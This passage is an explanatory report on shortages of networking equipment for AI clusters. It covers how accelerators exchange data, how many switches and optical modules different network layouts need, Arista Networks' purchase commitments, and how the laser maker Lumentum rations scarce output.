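# Shortages of networking equipment in AI data centers and what they show about the limits of compute growth

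## How an AI cluster is wired and which parts it needs

An AI cluster consists of accelerators and a network fast enough for them to work together on one job. Accelerators are the chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The largest clusters hold more than 100,000 accelerators. Their networks contain thousands of switches, a great deal of optical fiber, and several hundred thousand small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light and back.

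In 2025 and 2026, many suppliers of networking parts sold out, rationed their output or took orders a year or more ahead. A company might have enough accelerators and the electricity for them, but be unable to run them as one machine because it lacks lasers, switch chips or circuit boards. These shortages could slow the growth of frontier compute, the computing power available to developers of the most capable models, depending on how large each shortage is and how easily buyers can work around it. Judging either factor requires knowing what the network does and how many parts it needs.

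### Why accelerators exchange data

No single accelerator has the memory to hold a large model or the speed to train it in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the network traffic that each way of dividing it creates. Under data parallelism, every group of accelerators holds its own copy of the model and trains it on different text. Each copy produces its own gradients, which determine how far to adjust each parameter. The groups must combine these gradients before the next step, or the copies would become different models. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on successive accelerators, which pass along activations, the intermediate results that the next layer needs. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a layer, so the accelerators have to merge partial results several times per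 layer.

These exchanges differ in size and frequency. For a model about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Avesani and colleagues estimate that tensor parallelism over eight GPUs merges about 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds while the model computes its predictions. Data parallelism merges about 256 megabytes, but only once per update. The usual merging operation is AllReduce, which adds up the numbers from all p accelerators and leaves the total on each of them. If the accelerators form a ring and pass data to their neighbors, each one sends 2(p − 1)/p times the size of the data, which is nearly twice that size when p is large.

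A model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient has 140 gigabytes of gradients. If eight accelerators share each copy of the model, each accelerator holds 17.5 gigabytes of gradients and sends about 35 gigabytes. This takes about 0.35 seconds over a connection of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, and about 1.4 seconds at 200 gigabits per second. Training software hides part of this delay by starting the exchange before the calculation has finished, but the accelerators sit idle for the rest. The traffic also comes in bursts. Links run near full speed for some milliseconds and then carry almost nothing, so the average load on a link doesn't reliably indicate the speed it needs.

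### What a slow or incomplete network costs

Most large training runs are synchronous, so no accelerator can begin the next step until the slowest exchange has finished. Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRANSIT* on 64 Nvidia GPUs in 16 servers. When they cut one server's connection from 400 to 100 gigabits per second, the whole job ran at half speed. In separate runs with 16 or 24 GPUs, they cut every connection to a quarter of its speed, and training slowed by a factor of 2.4 or 1.5, depending on how they had divided the model.

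*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, describes a similar effect at production scale. During a training run on about 50,000 GPUs, one optical module on a switch malfunctioned. The fault interrupted links to four servers, three of which were working on the job, and slowed the entire run by about 25 percent for roughly a minute, even though the network had software designed to steer traffic around such faults.

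Communication between GPUs slows training even when the network works properly. The engineers who trained Apertus, a Swiss language model, on up to 4,096 GPUs reached around 80 percent of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) attributes the limit at large scale more to communication than to the chips' peak arithmetic speed.

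Losing network links can slow the exchange of data in a cluster by more than the lost capacity would explain. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, found this on conventional Ethernet when they removed links from a single switch in a cluster of 480 GPUs. They work for Nvidia, which sells the network they propose as a remedy, but they give concrete reasons why new clusters lack links: builders must connect hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables, construction dust gets into the connectors, and operators switch off faulty links.

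The owner of a cluster with too few networking parts therefore has two main options. They can leave the unconnected accelerators out of the large job and use them for smaller jobs that fit within a server or rack, or they can connect everything through a network with less bandwidth, which slows every accelerator to some degree. The runs by Kim and colleagues suggest that the second option is tolerable for some work, since a fourfold cut in bandwidth reduced one configuration's speed by only a third. But those runs used at most 24 GPUs, and the result may not hold for a job a thousand times larger.

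### Scale-up, scale-out and scale-across

Engineers divide the network of an AI cluster into layers by distance. The scale-up network connects accelerators within a rack or a group of racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, for example, joins 72 GPUs in one rack with more than 5,000 copper cables, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* (2025). The scale-out network connects servers and racks across a data center. The scale-across network connects separate data centers, which is necessary when no single site has the space or power for all the accelerators a company wants to use together.

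Scale-up links are by far the fastest in a cluster. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that in the servers the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, each GPU could exchange data at 200 gigabytes per second with GPUs in the same server and at 50 gigabytes per second with other servers. The gap was this large even though the GPUs were export versions of Nvidia's chips with reduced scale-up speed. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism, which requires constant small exchanges, inside the scale-up network and run data and pipeline parallelism over the slower layers.

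The division matters for shortages because the layers use different parts. Copper is adequate inside a rack, but each doubling of the data rate roughly halves the distance a copper cable can carry a clean signal. Scale-out and scale-across links mostly need fiber, which requires lasers. Demand for scale-across equipment is also new. Arista Networks, an American switch maker, sold little of this equipment in 2025, but in August 2026 it expected the equipment to bring in about 30 percent of its AI sales for the year, or roughly $1.1 billion of at least $3.6 billion (Arista Networks, 2026).

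### From one accelerator to another

To send gradient data to an accelerator in a distant rack, a server's network interface card reads the data directly from the sending accelerator's memory, bypassing the main processor, and places it in addressed packets. The card sends each packet as an electrical signal to an optical module, also known as a transceiver. Inside the module, a signal-processing chip cleans up the signal, a laser supplies light, and a modulator, which may be part of the laser chip, puts the data on the light. At the far end of the fiber, a second module turns the light back into an electrical signal for the switch.

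From that module, the signal still has to cross the switch's circuit board to reach the switch chip, usually a distance of 15 to 30 centimeters, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* reports a loss of up to 22 decibels between chip and module at 200 gigabits per second, which leaves less than 1 percent of the signal's power. The switch therefore needs good circuit-board material, and every module needs a signal-processing chip.

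The switch chip reads the address, selects an exit port and sends the bit through another module and another fiber. In a network with two tiers of switches, a bit bound for a distant rack passes through a switch near the sender, one in the upper tier and one near the receiver. It crosses four links, each with a module at both ends, before the receiving card writes it into the other accelerator's memory. Araujo and colleagues measured about 6.5 microseconds for a very small message to make such a trip.

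Older data centers needed far fewer modules because each rack had its own switch, close enough to the servers to use copper cables. Builders of AI clusters pack racks so densely with accelerators that they often move the first switch to the end of the row. They then need fiber between card and switch as well as between switches.

### The parts chain

An optical link depends on a long series of specialized manufacturers, starting with the companies that grow crystals of indium phosphide and slice them into wafers. Most lasers for fast optical links are made from this semiconductor. IDTechEx, a market-research firm, names four dominant wafer makers: Sumitomo Electric and JX of Japan, AXT of the United States, and Freiberger. Global Semi Research, a newsletter, puts Sumitomo's market share at about 42 percent, AXT's at 36 percent and JX's at 13 percent. These shares are best treated as rough,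 because the newsletter's capacity figures put Sumitomo's annual output at more than twice AXT's. By either measure, these three companies make nearly all the wafers.

This step is also exposed to politics, because AXT produces its wafers in China and needs a Chinese permit to export them. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $23 million, against a forecast of $27 million to $30 million, mainly because the Chinese government issued fewer permits than the company expected, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026). New capacity elsewhere will take time. JX Advanced Metals' *Decision on Capital Investment Policy to Significantly Expand InP Substrate Production Capacity* (2026) provides for up to 120 billion yen of investment over four years.

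Next, a specialized plant grows thin crystal layers on the wafer, and a chip factory turns these into lasers. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) makes the light and puts the data on it in one chip. A continuous-wave (CW) laser supplies only steady light, and a separate chip adds the data. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) describes the American company Lumentum as the leading supplier of indium phosphide lasers, especially EMLs. Coherent, also American, makes indium phosphide devices in Sherman, Texas. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls the Sherman plant the first and largest high-volume plant for six-inch wafers. A six-inch wafer has four times the area of a three-inch one, so switching to the larger size can raise output considerably without a matching increase in the number of wafers.

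Module makers combine the lasers with a signal-processing chip, light detectors and fiber connectors in a plug-in housing. In a conference presentation, Nvidia (2025) showed eight lasers in a conventional module of 1.6 terabits per second, or one for every 200 gigabits per second, though some newer designs need fewer. According to The Next Platform, the signal-processing chip uses 20 of the 30 watts that the conventional module consumes.

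The switch chip and the finished switch are at the other end of the chain, where there are few suppliers to choose from. Araujo and colleagues ran their design on four clusters, whose switch chips all came from Broadcom or Nvidia and whose network cards came from those two companies and AMD. Four clusters are a small sample, but they include some of the largest in operation. Nvidia builds switches around its own chips, while Arista buys chips for its switches from Broadcom and others. Either way, the manufacturer mounts the switch chip on a large multilayer circuit board, along with memory and an ordinary processor to run the switch's software. Any of these parts could run short. On Arista Networks' *ANET Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Jayshree Ullal said that wafers, silicon chips, processors, optics and memory were in short supply across the industry.

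### How many switches and modules a cluster takes

The number of parts depends on how many tiers the network has and on the radix of its switches, meaning the number of ports on each. The calculation is simplest for a non-blocking network, in which all accelerators can send at full speed at once, however they are paired. This requires every switch below the top tier to have as much capacity upward as downward.

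In a two-tier network of k-port switches, each lower switch connects to k/2 accelerators and k/2 upper switches. Each upper switch can connect to k lower switches, so the full network has k lower and k/2 upper switches and serves k × k/2 = k²/2 accelerators. That is 3/k switches and two links per accelerator, with one link from the accelerator to its lower switch and one from that switch to the upper tier.

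A third tier multiplies the maximum number of accelerators by k/2, to k³/4. The network then needs 5/k switches and three links per accelerator. With 64-port switches (k = 64), two tiers connect up to 2,048 accelerators using 96 switches, and three tiers connect up to 65,536 using 5,120. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the same totals.

If each of those 65,536 accelerators has one 800-gigabit-per-second connection, then at three links per accelerator the cluster has 196,608 links. If every link is optical, with a module at each end, the cluster needs 393,216 modules, or six per accelerator. Nvidia's planning example has the same ratio, with 2.4 million modules for 400,000 GPUs.

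Arranging the same switch chips differently reduces the number of switches and optical modules needed. A chip with 64 ports of 800 gigabits can also run as 512 ports of 100 gigabits. The builder splits each accelerator's connection into eight 100-gigabit connections and gives each its own two-tier network, called a plane. At 3/512 switches per accelerator, a plane for 65,536 accelerators takes 384 switches, so eight planes take 3,072. Each accelerator now needs the equivalent of two full-speed fiber links instead of three, so the module count falls to the equivalent of 262,144 full-speed modules. Araujo and colleagues likewise find that this design needs two-thirds as many optical modules and three-fifths as many switches.

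Copper cables reduce both module counts. If every accelerator were close enough to its first switch for a copper cable, one link per accelerator would need no modules. Few large clusters can achieve this because of the distances described above, so the last column of the table is a lower bound for each design.

| Network for 65,536 accelerators at 800 gigabits per second | Switches | Modules, all links optical | Modules, copper to the first switch |
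|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, 64 ports per switch | 5,120 | 393,216 | 262,144 |
| Eight two-tier planes, 512 ports per switch | 3,072 | 262,144 | 131,072 |

At one laser per 200 gigabits, the three-tier network with optical links throughout needs about 1.6 million lasers, and the eight-plane network needs about 1 million. The choice of layout can therefore change demand for lasers by more than half a million in a single cluster.

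Demand for parts rises faster than the number of accelerators when a cluster grows large enough to need another tier of switches. A non-blocking network of 100,000 accelerators is too large for three tiers of 64-port switches. A fourth tier would raise the requirement to 7/k switches and four links per accelerator, or about 10,900 switches and 800,000 modules in total. Eight two-tier planes can hold up to 131,072 accelerators, and for 100,000 they would need about 4,700 switches and the equivalent of 400,000 modules. The move to planes therefore relieves a shortage of optics and switches most in the largest clusters.

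A network split into eight planes needs network cards that can spread packets evenly across all eight and handle packets that arrive out of order, which older cards could not do. The builder also needs extra hardware to sort the fibers. Araujo and colleagues report that OpenAI and Microsoft already train frontier models on such networks, so the industry has already made part of this saving and cannot make that part again.

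A buyer can also give up the non-blocking property. *RailX* (2025) compares the standard two-tier network of 64-port switches with a "tapered" one, in which each lower switch has three times as much capacity downward as upward. The tapered network connects 3,072 chips instead of 2,048, but each chip gets only a third of the bandwidth across it. By the same counting as before, it needs 80 switches instead of 96, which is about 44 percent fewer per accelerator. This is the thinner network described earlier, and how much it slows training depends on how much of the traffic the developers can keep local.

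### What the network costs

Few large buyers disclose what they pay for networking equipment, so estimates of the network's price rest on assumptions. Wang, Lei and Dong (2026), in *Multi-Plane HyperX*, priced both layouts for 65,536 connections of 1.6 terabits per second, twice the speed in the example above. Assuming $40,000 per switch and $1,200 per full-speed module, they estimated $10,323 per accelerator for the three-tier network and $5,075 for the eight-plane one. Only part of the difference reflects a saving in parts, because they also assumed that eight slow modules cost $800 together, a third less than one fast module of the same total capacity.

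If the rest of the cluster costs $50,000 per accelerator, a round number for illustration, the network would make up about 9 percent of the total cost in the cheaper layout and 17 percent in the more expensive one by these estimates. Both figures leave out the network cards and the scale-up network, so the full share would be higher.

Modules make up 63 to 70 percent of this cost in the estimates by Wang and colleagues. The Next Platform reports anecdotal figures of 75 to 80 percent for optics and cables together. At the assumed prices, the six modules that connect one accelerator cost $7,200. An accelerator worth several times as much cannot join the job without them, so buyers have good reason to order early and pay extra for a reliable supply.

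### How buyers secure scarce parts

Lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. When it grows to a year or more, a buyer has to order parts for clusters whose design may still change.

At the end of March 2026, Arista had $8.9 billion in purchase commitments, which are orders it is legally required to take and pay for. Most of this was for chips. The total was up from $6.8 billion three months earlier and was more than three times Arista's revenue for the quarter.

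A long-term supply agreement reserves part of a supplier's output for one customer for a year or more, often in return for money up front. Lumentum has reserved indium phosphide wafer capacity at AXT for six years, with two deposits of $43.5 million that count toward later purchases, according to Boardroom Alpha, a service that summarizes company filings. The contract includes remedies if AXT delivers too little. Coherent has a three-year agreement with AXT and its Chinese subsidiary Tongmei, with a prepayment of $22.3 million, according to a July 2026 filing summarized by Boardroom Alpha (2026).

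Allocation means that a supplier rations scarce output among its customers by some rule other than who ordered first. Lumentum did this in 2025, serving its key accounts first when demand for its lasers exceeded its capacity by roughly 30 percent.

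## Arista: a switch maker's orders for parts it could not get fast enough

Arista designs switches and writes the software that runs them, but it outsources most of the manufacturing to contract manufacturers, which buy components and assemble the products. Arista orders some of the most important parts itself, including chips. When parts become scarce, it has to order earlier and in larger amounts. As a listed company, it publishes the total of its binding orders every quarter, and that total doubled between September 2025 and June 2026. A severe shortage could explain a rise of this size, but so could other causes, and Arista's sales growth accelerated over the same period.

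### From long lead times to record growth

When Arista reported its third-quarter results in November 2025, its components had lead times of 38 to 52 weeks, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Ullal described demand as robust, and the company forecast revenue of $10.65 billion for 2026, including $2.75 billion from AI data centers.

On the same call, Arista Networks (2025) reported $7 billion in purchase commitments and inventory combined, up from $5.7 billion three months earlier. Only $4.8 billion of the $7 billion was commitments. The rest was stock the company already owned, so the $7 billion isn't comparable with the later totals for commitments alone.

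Memory was the first part to cause serious trouble, and the shortage then spread to chips of every kind. In May 2026, Ullal expected the problem to last one or two years.

Ullal was more optimistic on the second-quarter call in August. She said that supply was still tight and component costs were still rising across the industry, but that Arista Networks was making "solid progress" with its own supply. *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues* (Cooney, 2026) also reported signs of improvement. Arista now forecast revenue of roughly $12.7 billion for 2026.

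In November 2026, Arista reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 58.5 percent from a year earlier. This was its fastest growth since it listed its shares in 2014 (Wheatley, 2026, *Supermicro and Arista Networks crush expectations as AI infrastructure wins again*). Product revenue grew 66.9 percent (Telecompaper, *Arista delivers 59% Q3 growth on higher product, services turnover*). The company forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $3.9 billion to $4.0 billion. If it reaches the midpoint, its 2026 revenue will be about $13.35 billion, a quarter more than it expected in November 2025.

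| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments at the end of the quarter | $4.8bn | $6.8bn | $8.9bn | $9.7bn | — |
| Revenue | $2.31bn | about $2.5bn | $2.71bn | $3.04bn | $3.66bn |
| Revenue growth on a year earlier | 27.5% | — | 35.1% | 37.7% | 58.5% |
| Gross margin | 64.6% | — | 61.9% | 62.9% | 63.6% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods and services sold. The table uses the figures under standard US accounting rules. Arista also publishes a slightly higher adjusted margin, which was 64.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 65.2 percent a year earlier, according to *Arista Networks Q3 2026 Earnings* (Pawar, 2026).

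Most of the increase in commitments came between September 2025 and March 2026, when they rose by 85 percent, far faster than sales. Between March and June, they rose by 9 percent, the same rate as the company's cost of revenue. The slowdown fits Ullal's more confident tone in August, although it could also mean that Arista had by then ordered as much as it dared.

### What Arista has promised to buy

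Arista Networks' *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's report to the US securities regulator for the quarter ending June 30, gives the most detailed account of the commitments. The $9.7 billion covers orders for finished goods and for what the company calls strategic components. Arista cannot cancel the orders, and it can postpone or change them before delivery only if the supplier agrees.

Arista's ability to postpone orders depends on the market. While parts are scarce, a supplier loses little by letting Arista wait, because another customer will buy them. Once parts are plentiful, Arista would have more reason to postpone, but the supplier would be less willing to agree. The non-cancellable terms are therefore likely to constrain Arista most after a shortage has ended.

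Arista expected to receive $9.4 billion of the $9.7 billion within 12 months and only $0.3 billion later, although it describes the commitments as multiyear. Three months earlier, the split had been $7.6 billion and $1.3 billion. Some of the orders in the later group will have moved into the 12-month window because three months had passed. But Arista can't have placed many new orders for delivery after June 2027, or more than $0.3 billion would have remained.

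These dates also help to show whether commitments rose because the company ordered more each month or because it waited longer for delivery. A company that orders $500 million of parts a month and waits six months for them has $3 billion in outstanding commitments. If the wait grows to a year, its commitments double to $6 billion, even though it needs and receives no more parts each month than before.

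Arista's commitments probably doubled mainly because it ordered more. Its lead times were already 38 to 52 weeks when it had $4.8 billion in commitments. If longer waits alone had doubled that total, typical lead times would have grown to well over a year, and a large part of the orders would have been due after June 2027. Arista expected nearly everything sooner. However, the delivery dates are only expectations, and suppliers often deliver late in a shortage.

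Arista bears most of the risk of these orders. At the end of June, its customers had signed binding agreements worth $875 million, mainly for future product shipments. That was less than a tenth of what Arista had promised its suppliers. Arista also bases its purchases on other customer orders and deployment plans, but these are less binding. Two customers accounted for 42 percent of its revenue in 2025, and if either cut its plans, Arista could be left with parts for switches that nobody had ordered.

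Arista can afford this risk. It held $13.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, more than its total commitments. It had also paid little in advance, with $124 million on deposit with contract manufacturers, up from $53 million in December. A smaller switch maker couldn't easily commit to buying $9.7 billion of parts, so in a long shortage Arista's balance sheet may help it as much as its engineering does.

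### About twice a year's costs

The $9.4 billion in commitments due within a year was about twice Arista's expected cost of goods sold for all of 2026. The August forecast put 2026 revenue at roughly $12.7 billion, which at a gross margin of 63 percent implies costs of about $4.7 billion.

This comparison overstates the excess because the $9.4 billion was due between July 2026 and June 2027, when Arista expects to sell far more than it did in early 2026. Revenue for the second half of 2026 should be about $7.6 billion. If revenue in the first half of 2027 is again 59 percent higher than a year earlier, revenue for the 12 months will be about $16.7 billion and the cost of sales about $6.1 billion. The orders would then be about one and a half times that cost.

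Even growth this fast wouldn't use up the parts Arista has ordered. To turn $9.4 billion of purchases into sales within the year at a 63 percent margin, Arista would need about $25 billion in revenue. It would have to earn nearly $18 billion of that in the first half of 2027, three times as much as in the first half of 2026.

Sales also don't fully measure how many parts Arista takes in. Some parts go into inventory, and others go into switches that Arista has delivered but can't yet count as sold because the contract gives the customer time to test them first. In the first half of 2026, the products that Arista counted as sold cost $2.0 billion, its inventory grew by $0.3 billion, and the cost of delivered equipment awaiting acceptance or otherwise deferred grew by $0.4 billion. Arista therefore took in roughly $2.7 billion of goods. This slightly overstates its purchases, since the cost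 of products also includes freight, tariffs and overheads.

Over the same six months, Arista's commitments rose from $6.8 billion to $9.7 billion. Since $2.7 billion of goods arrived in that time, Arista must have placed about $5.6 billion of new orders, roughly twice as much as it received.

If inventory and deferred goods keep growing at the same pace, they will take up another $1.4 billion in the year to June 2027. Together with the $6.1 billion for sales, that accounts for $7.5 billion of the $9.4 billion in orders. The remaining $1.9 billion, a fifth of the total, needs another explanation. This estimate already assumes that sales growth stays at its highest rate in more than a decade. If first-half growth fell to 30 percent in 2027, the unexplained part would be about $2.5 billion.

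### Why Arista ordered so much

In its filing, Arista gives three reasons for the larger commitments: to keep up with the rapid deployment of AI networks, to cope with tight supplies of memory and other chips, and to shorten lead times overall. It also expects commitments to remain high while it brings new products to market. The filing doesn't divide the total among these purposes, but other figures in it limit how much some of them could account for.

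Expected growth is clearly the largest part, and so far events have justified it. At the end of September 2025, Arista had $7 billion in inventory and commitments, while its revenue forecast implied less than $4 billion in costs for 2026. It then sold much more than it had forecast. Its costs for the five quarters from October 2025 to December 2026 are likely to reach about $5.8 billion, and it also needs around $2.5 billion in inventory. Together these come to more than $7 billion, so the 2025 orders were not inflated, at least in total.

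Higher part prices probably explain much less of the rise in commitments. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Arista's costs rose from 34.8 to 37.1 cents per dollar of revenue. If higher part prices had caused the whole change and Arista had left its own prices alone, its costs per product would have risen by about 7 percent. The company attributes most of the change to a larger share of sales to big customers, who get bigger discounts. However, Arista may have passed some price increases on to its customers, which would hide them in this calculation. The switches it sold in the spring also contained parts bought months earlier, so the orders outstanding in June may include price increases that hadn't yet reached its costs. Memory in particular may have become much more expensive in the meantime. Still, prices would have had to double to explain the rise in commitments since September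 2025, and Arista's margins show no sign of an increase that large across all parts.

A safety stock is harder to rule out, because it could still be on order. It had not piled up in warehouses by June. Inventory was 13 percent higher than in December, but most of the increase was equipment that customers were trying out. Without this equipment, inventory had grown by only 4 percent, while quarterly revenue had grown by more than a fifth. Stocks of raw materials rose by 41 percent, to $860 million, which could be a deliberate reserve or parts waiting for a missing component. A switch missing only its memory can't leave the factory, and the parts already bought for it count as inventory in the meantime.

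New products increase orders because a manufacturer needs parts for the old and new models at the same time. In August, Arista announced a 100-terabit-per-second switch and its first liquid-cooled models. By November it had added a rack-scale system that connects up to 144 accelerators, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Arista Networks Q3 2026* (2026). Each of these needs chips that older models can't use. Arista warns in its filing that changes in products and demand raise the risk of obsolete inventory and supplier charges. It faces this risk because it orders parts a year ahead, and switch speeds double every few years.

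Finally, part of the total may count the same goods twice. Arista orders chips directly and also orders finished switches that contain those chips. Suppose a switch costs $20,000 to make, including $8,000 for its main chip. If Arista buys the chip and lends it to the manufacturer, it owes $8,000 to the chip supplier and $12,000 to the manufacturer, for a correct total of $20,000. But if the manufacturer's order covers the full price of the switch, and Arista later gets credit for the chip, the commitments add up to $28,000. The filing mentions chips "consigned to contract manufacturers", which suggests the first arrangement, at least for those chips. It doesn't state whether Arista has removed every overlap. Even a modest overlap could account for much of the unexplained $1.9 billion.

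This evidence doesn't settle whether Arista engaged in order inflation, that is, ordering more than it needed because it expected to receive only part of the order. The terms are binding, so a supplier that unexpectedly delivered in full could demand full payment. Over-ordering could still be rational for a company with $13 billion in cash and a gross margin above 60 percent. Too many memory chips are a smaller problem for it than too few, because a missing chip can hold up the sale of an entire switch. Arista's commitments built up in a similar way during the shortage that began in 2021.

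### Fast growth while parts were short

Arista's revenue growth rate more than doubled, from 27.5 to 58.5 percent, during a year in which its executives repeatedly called supply a problem. This doesn't mean that the shortage was mild or the complaints exaggerated, because demand can exceed supply even when both are growing quickly. Supermicro, an American maker of AI servers, grew even faster. Its quarterly sales almost quadrupled to $19.95 billion, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, still said that it was selling its products as fast as it could build them, as Wheatley reported.

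Revenue is also an unreliable guide to when parts arrived. At the end of June, Arista had $1.6 billion in deferred cost of goods sold, mostly for switches that it had delivered but not yet counted as sold. At its second-quarter product margin, this equipment would bring in about $4 billion. Product revenue rose by $585 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. If customers had accepted an additional seventh of this equipment, that would have produced the whole rise, even if Arista had received no extra parts in the third quarter. Arista cautions in its filing that near-term revenue may reflect customers' earlier commitments and not current demand.

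This effect can't explain the growth over longer periods. In the first half of 2026, revenue was 36.5 percent higher than a year earlier. Adding the growth in deferred revenue, which covers goods and support that customers have paid for or been billed for in advance, lowers the increase only slightly, to about 35 percent. Arista was delivering far more equipment, so its suppliers must have delivered far more parts.

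Arista's forecasts also suggest that the supply limit it saw in late 2025 was well below what it could achieve within a year. In November 2025, it already knew that its components took up to a year to arrive, and it presumably set its 2026 forecast with that in mind. It then found enough parts for about $2.7 billion of additional revenue. At its usual margin, those parts cost about $1 billion. Some were probably already on order, and suppliers may have delivered others early or expanded their output.

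Arista's published figures don't show how much it could have sold with unlimited parts, so they can't establish the size of the shortage. Ullal's statements show that the company expected to sell more if it could get more parts, but not whether the gap was 5 percent of revenue or 50. Arista also has reasons to emphasize scarcity, since doing so helps justify its high purchase commitments to investors and encourages customers to order early. But it has placed binding orders for parts, which would be an expensive way to support an exaggerated claim. The evidence is good that parts were hard to get and that Arista had to plan further ahead, but much weaker that the shortage reduced its total output by a large amount.

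Arista's purchase commitments will become more informative as sales catch up with them. They rose from one and a half times the annual rate of its costs in September 2025 to a little over twice that rate in March 2026, and the ratio was steady through June. Costs then jumped with revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so Arista would have needed about $11.5 billion in commitments at the end of September to keep the same ratio. A lower total would suggest that it had begun to work through its orders or that shorter lead times allowed it to order later, while a higher one would suggest that it still expected very fast growth or trouble getting parts.

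Arista's orders also cover more than AI clusters. Its August target for AI networks was about 28 percent of the revenue it forecast for 2026, with the rest expected from ordinary data centers, office networks and support contracts. Arista doesn't divide its $9.7 billion in commitments this way, but some of that money will go into equipment that never connects an accelerator. A shortage of memory or processors affects all of these products, and the company can decide which to build first.

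Arista mentions the "prioritization of customer orders" in its filing but doesn't explain who gets priority. Its sales have shifted toward large customers, which is consistent with serving the biggest cloud companies first. But demand from those companies also grew fastest, so the same shift would have occurred if every customer had waited equally long.

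## Lumentum: how a sold-out laser maker divides its output

Lumentum's executives have directly estimated how far demand for their products exceeds supply, which Arista's figures can't show for its own. In 2025, demand for Lumentum's lasers exceeded its capacity by about 30 percent, and in August 2026 chief executive Michael Hurlston said that the gap had not narrowed for EMLs, one of its main products. Yet the company's revenue more than doubled in the year to September 2026. Understanding how revenue grew this much during a shortage requires knowing which lasers each figure covers and why a laser maker can't quickly expand its output.

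### How indium phosphide becomes a laser

Most advanced chips are made on silicon wafers 12 inches across. Indium phosphide is brittle, and its crystals are hard to grow because phosphorus escapes from the hot melt, so laser makers have mostly used indium phosphide wafers two to four inches across. A three-inch wafer has one-sixteenth the area of a 12-inch one.

The laser maker heats the wafer in a sealed reactor and passes gases containing indium, phosphorus and other elements over it. Atoms from the gases form crystal layers on the wafer, some only a few nanometers thick. The thickness and composition of these layers determine the wavelength of the light, so small variations across the wafer put some lasers outside the specification. EMLs take more work than CW lasers because the modulator needs a different crystal from the laser beside it. Manufacturers commonly grow the layers for one,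 etch part of them away, and return the wafer to the reactor to grow the other.

The manufacturer then etches the chips, adds metal contacts, splits the wafer, coats the cut edges and tests the lasers. Losses compound over these steps. If a process has ten steps and each one spoils 5 percent of the chips, about 60 percent survive. Reducing the loss to 3 percent per step raises the survival rate to 74 percent, so the same wafers and machines produce 23 percent more lasers.

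Lumentum has gained a lot of output by improving yields and speeding up processing. In November 2025, it expected these changes to produce about 40 percent more units from a wafer plant whose capacity it had already assigned to customers, according to AllMind's *Q1 2026 Lumentum Holdings Inc Earnings Call*. It had planned to finish this expansion in three quarters but completed more than half of it in one, according to StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a record of the February 2026 earnings call. Such gains come much sooner than a new factory, but they shrink as yields approach 100 percent.

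Customers also have to approve lasers from a new production line, and they are cautious because a single faulty module can slow a training run on tens of thousands of GPUs. Life tests commonly run sample lasers at high temperature for 2,000 to 5,000 hours, or about three to seven months. New machines in an existing plant require similar checks. Lumentum is qualifying its processes for both EMLs and CW lasers on new equipment at its two Japanese plants, according to StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the August 2026 call.

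### Wafers, export permits and the other large laser maker

In February 2025, China began to require export permits for indium phosphide and for trimethylindium and triethylindium, two compounds that laser makers use to carry indium into the reactor. The controls can therefore affect a laser maker that buys all its wafers in Japan, if it gets these two compounds from China. China still allows exports with a permit, but the controls make deliveries hard to predict, as AXT's missed revenue forecast for late 2025 showed.

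Wafers were not Lumentum's main constraint in the spring of 2026. Hurlston had felt fairly comfortable about the supply until demand surged for the high-power lasers used in co-packaged optics. Lumentum then signed its six-year agreement with AXT. In August, the bottleneck was mainly in turning wafers into lasers. According to StatementDog, Hurlston considered the wafers from AXT and a Japanese supplier sufficient, but warned that this "may not be true a quarter or two from now".

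Lumentum and Coherent together hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, according to James (2026) in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. James presumably means capacity for making lasers and other devices, since other companies dominate wafer supply. LITE Research's *NVIDIA strategic partnership and $2B equity investment (March 2026)*, a page on an anonymous investment site, calls the two companies a duopoly in EMLs sold to outside customers. That is an exaggeration, because Mitsubishi Electric and Broadcom sell EMLs too.

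Coherent has relied on larger wafers to expand. In November 2025, it planned to double its indium phosphide capacity within about a year, using six-inch production lines in Texas and Sweden. Like Lumentum, it makes optical modules and needs some of its own lasers for them. A module maker that can't get enough lasers from Lumentum may therefore have to turn to another competitor.

Chinese companies are also building indium phosphide plants. Hurlston said in August that these competitors had not affected Lumentum's results and that some of those announcing large capacities had yet to deliver any lasers. He has an interest in saying so, but the premium Lumentum could charge for its lasers supports his view for now.

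### Which lasers are 30 percent short

Accounts of Lumentum's May 2026 earnings call apply the 30 percent gap to different products. BitcoinMiningStock's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* reports that demand exceeds supply by more than 30 percent for pump lasers, which power the amplifiers on long fiber routes. Converge Digest's *lumentum revenue soars 90 as ai data center optics drive record quarter* reports a 30 percent gap for EMLs and a larger one for pump lasers.

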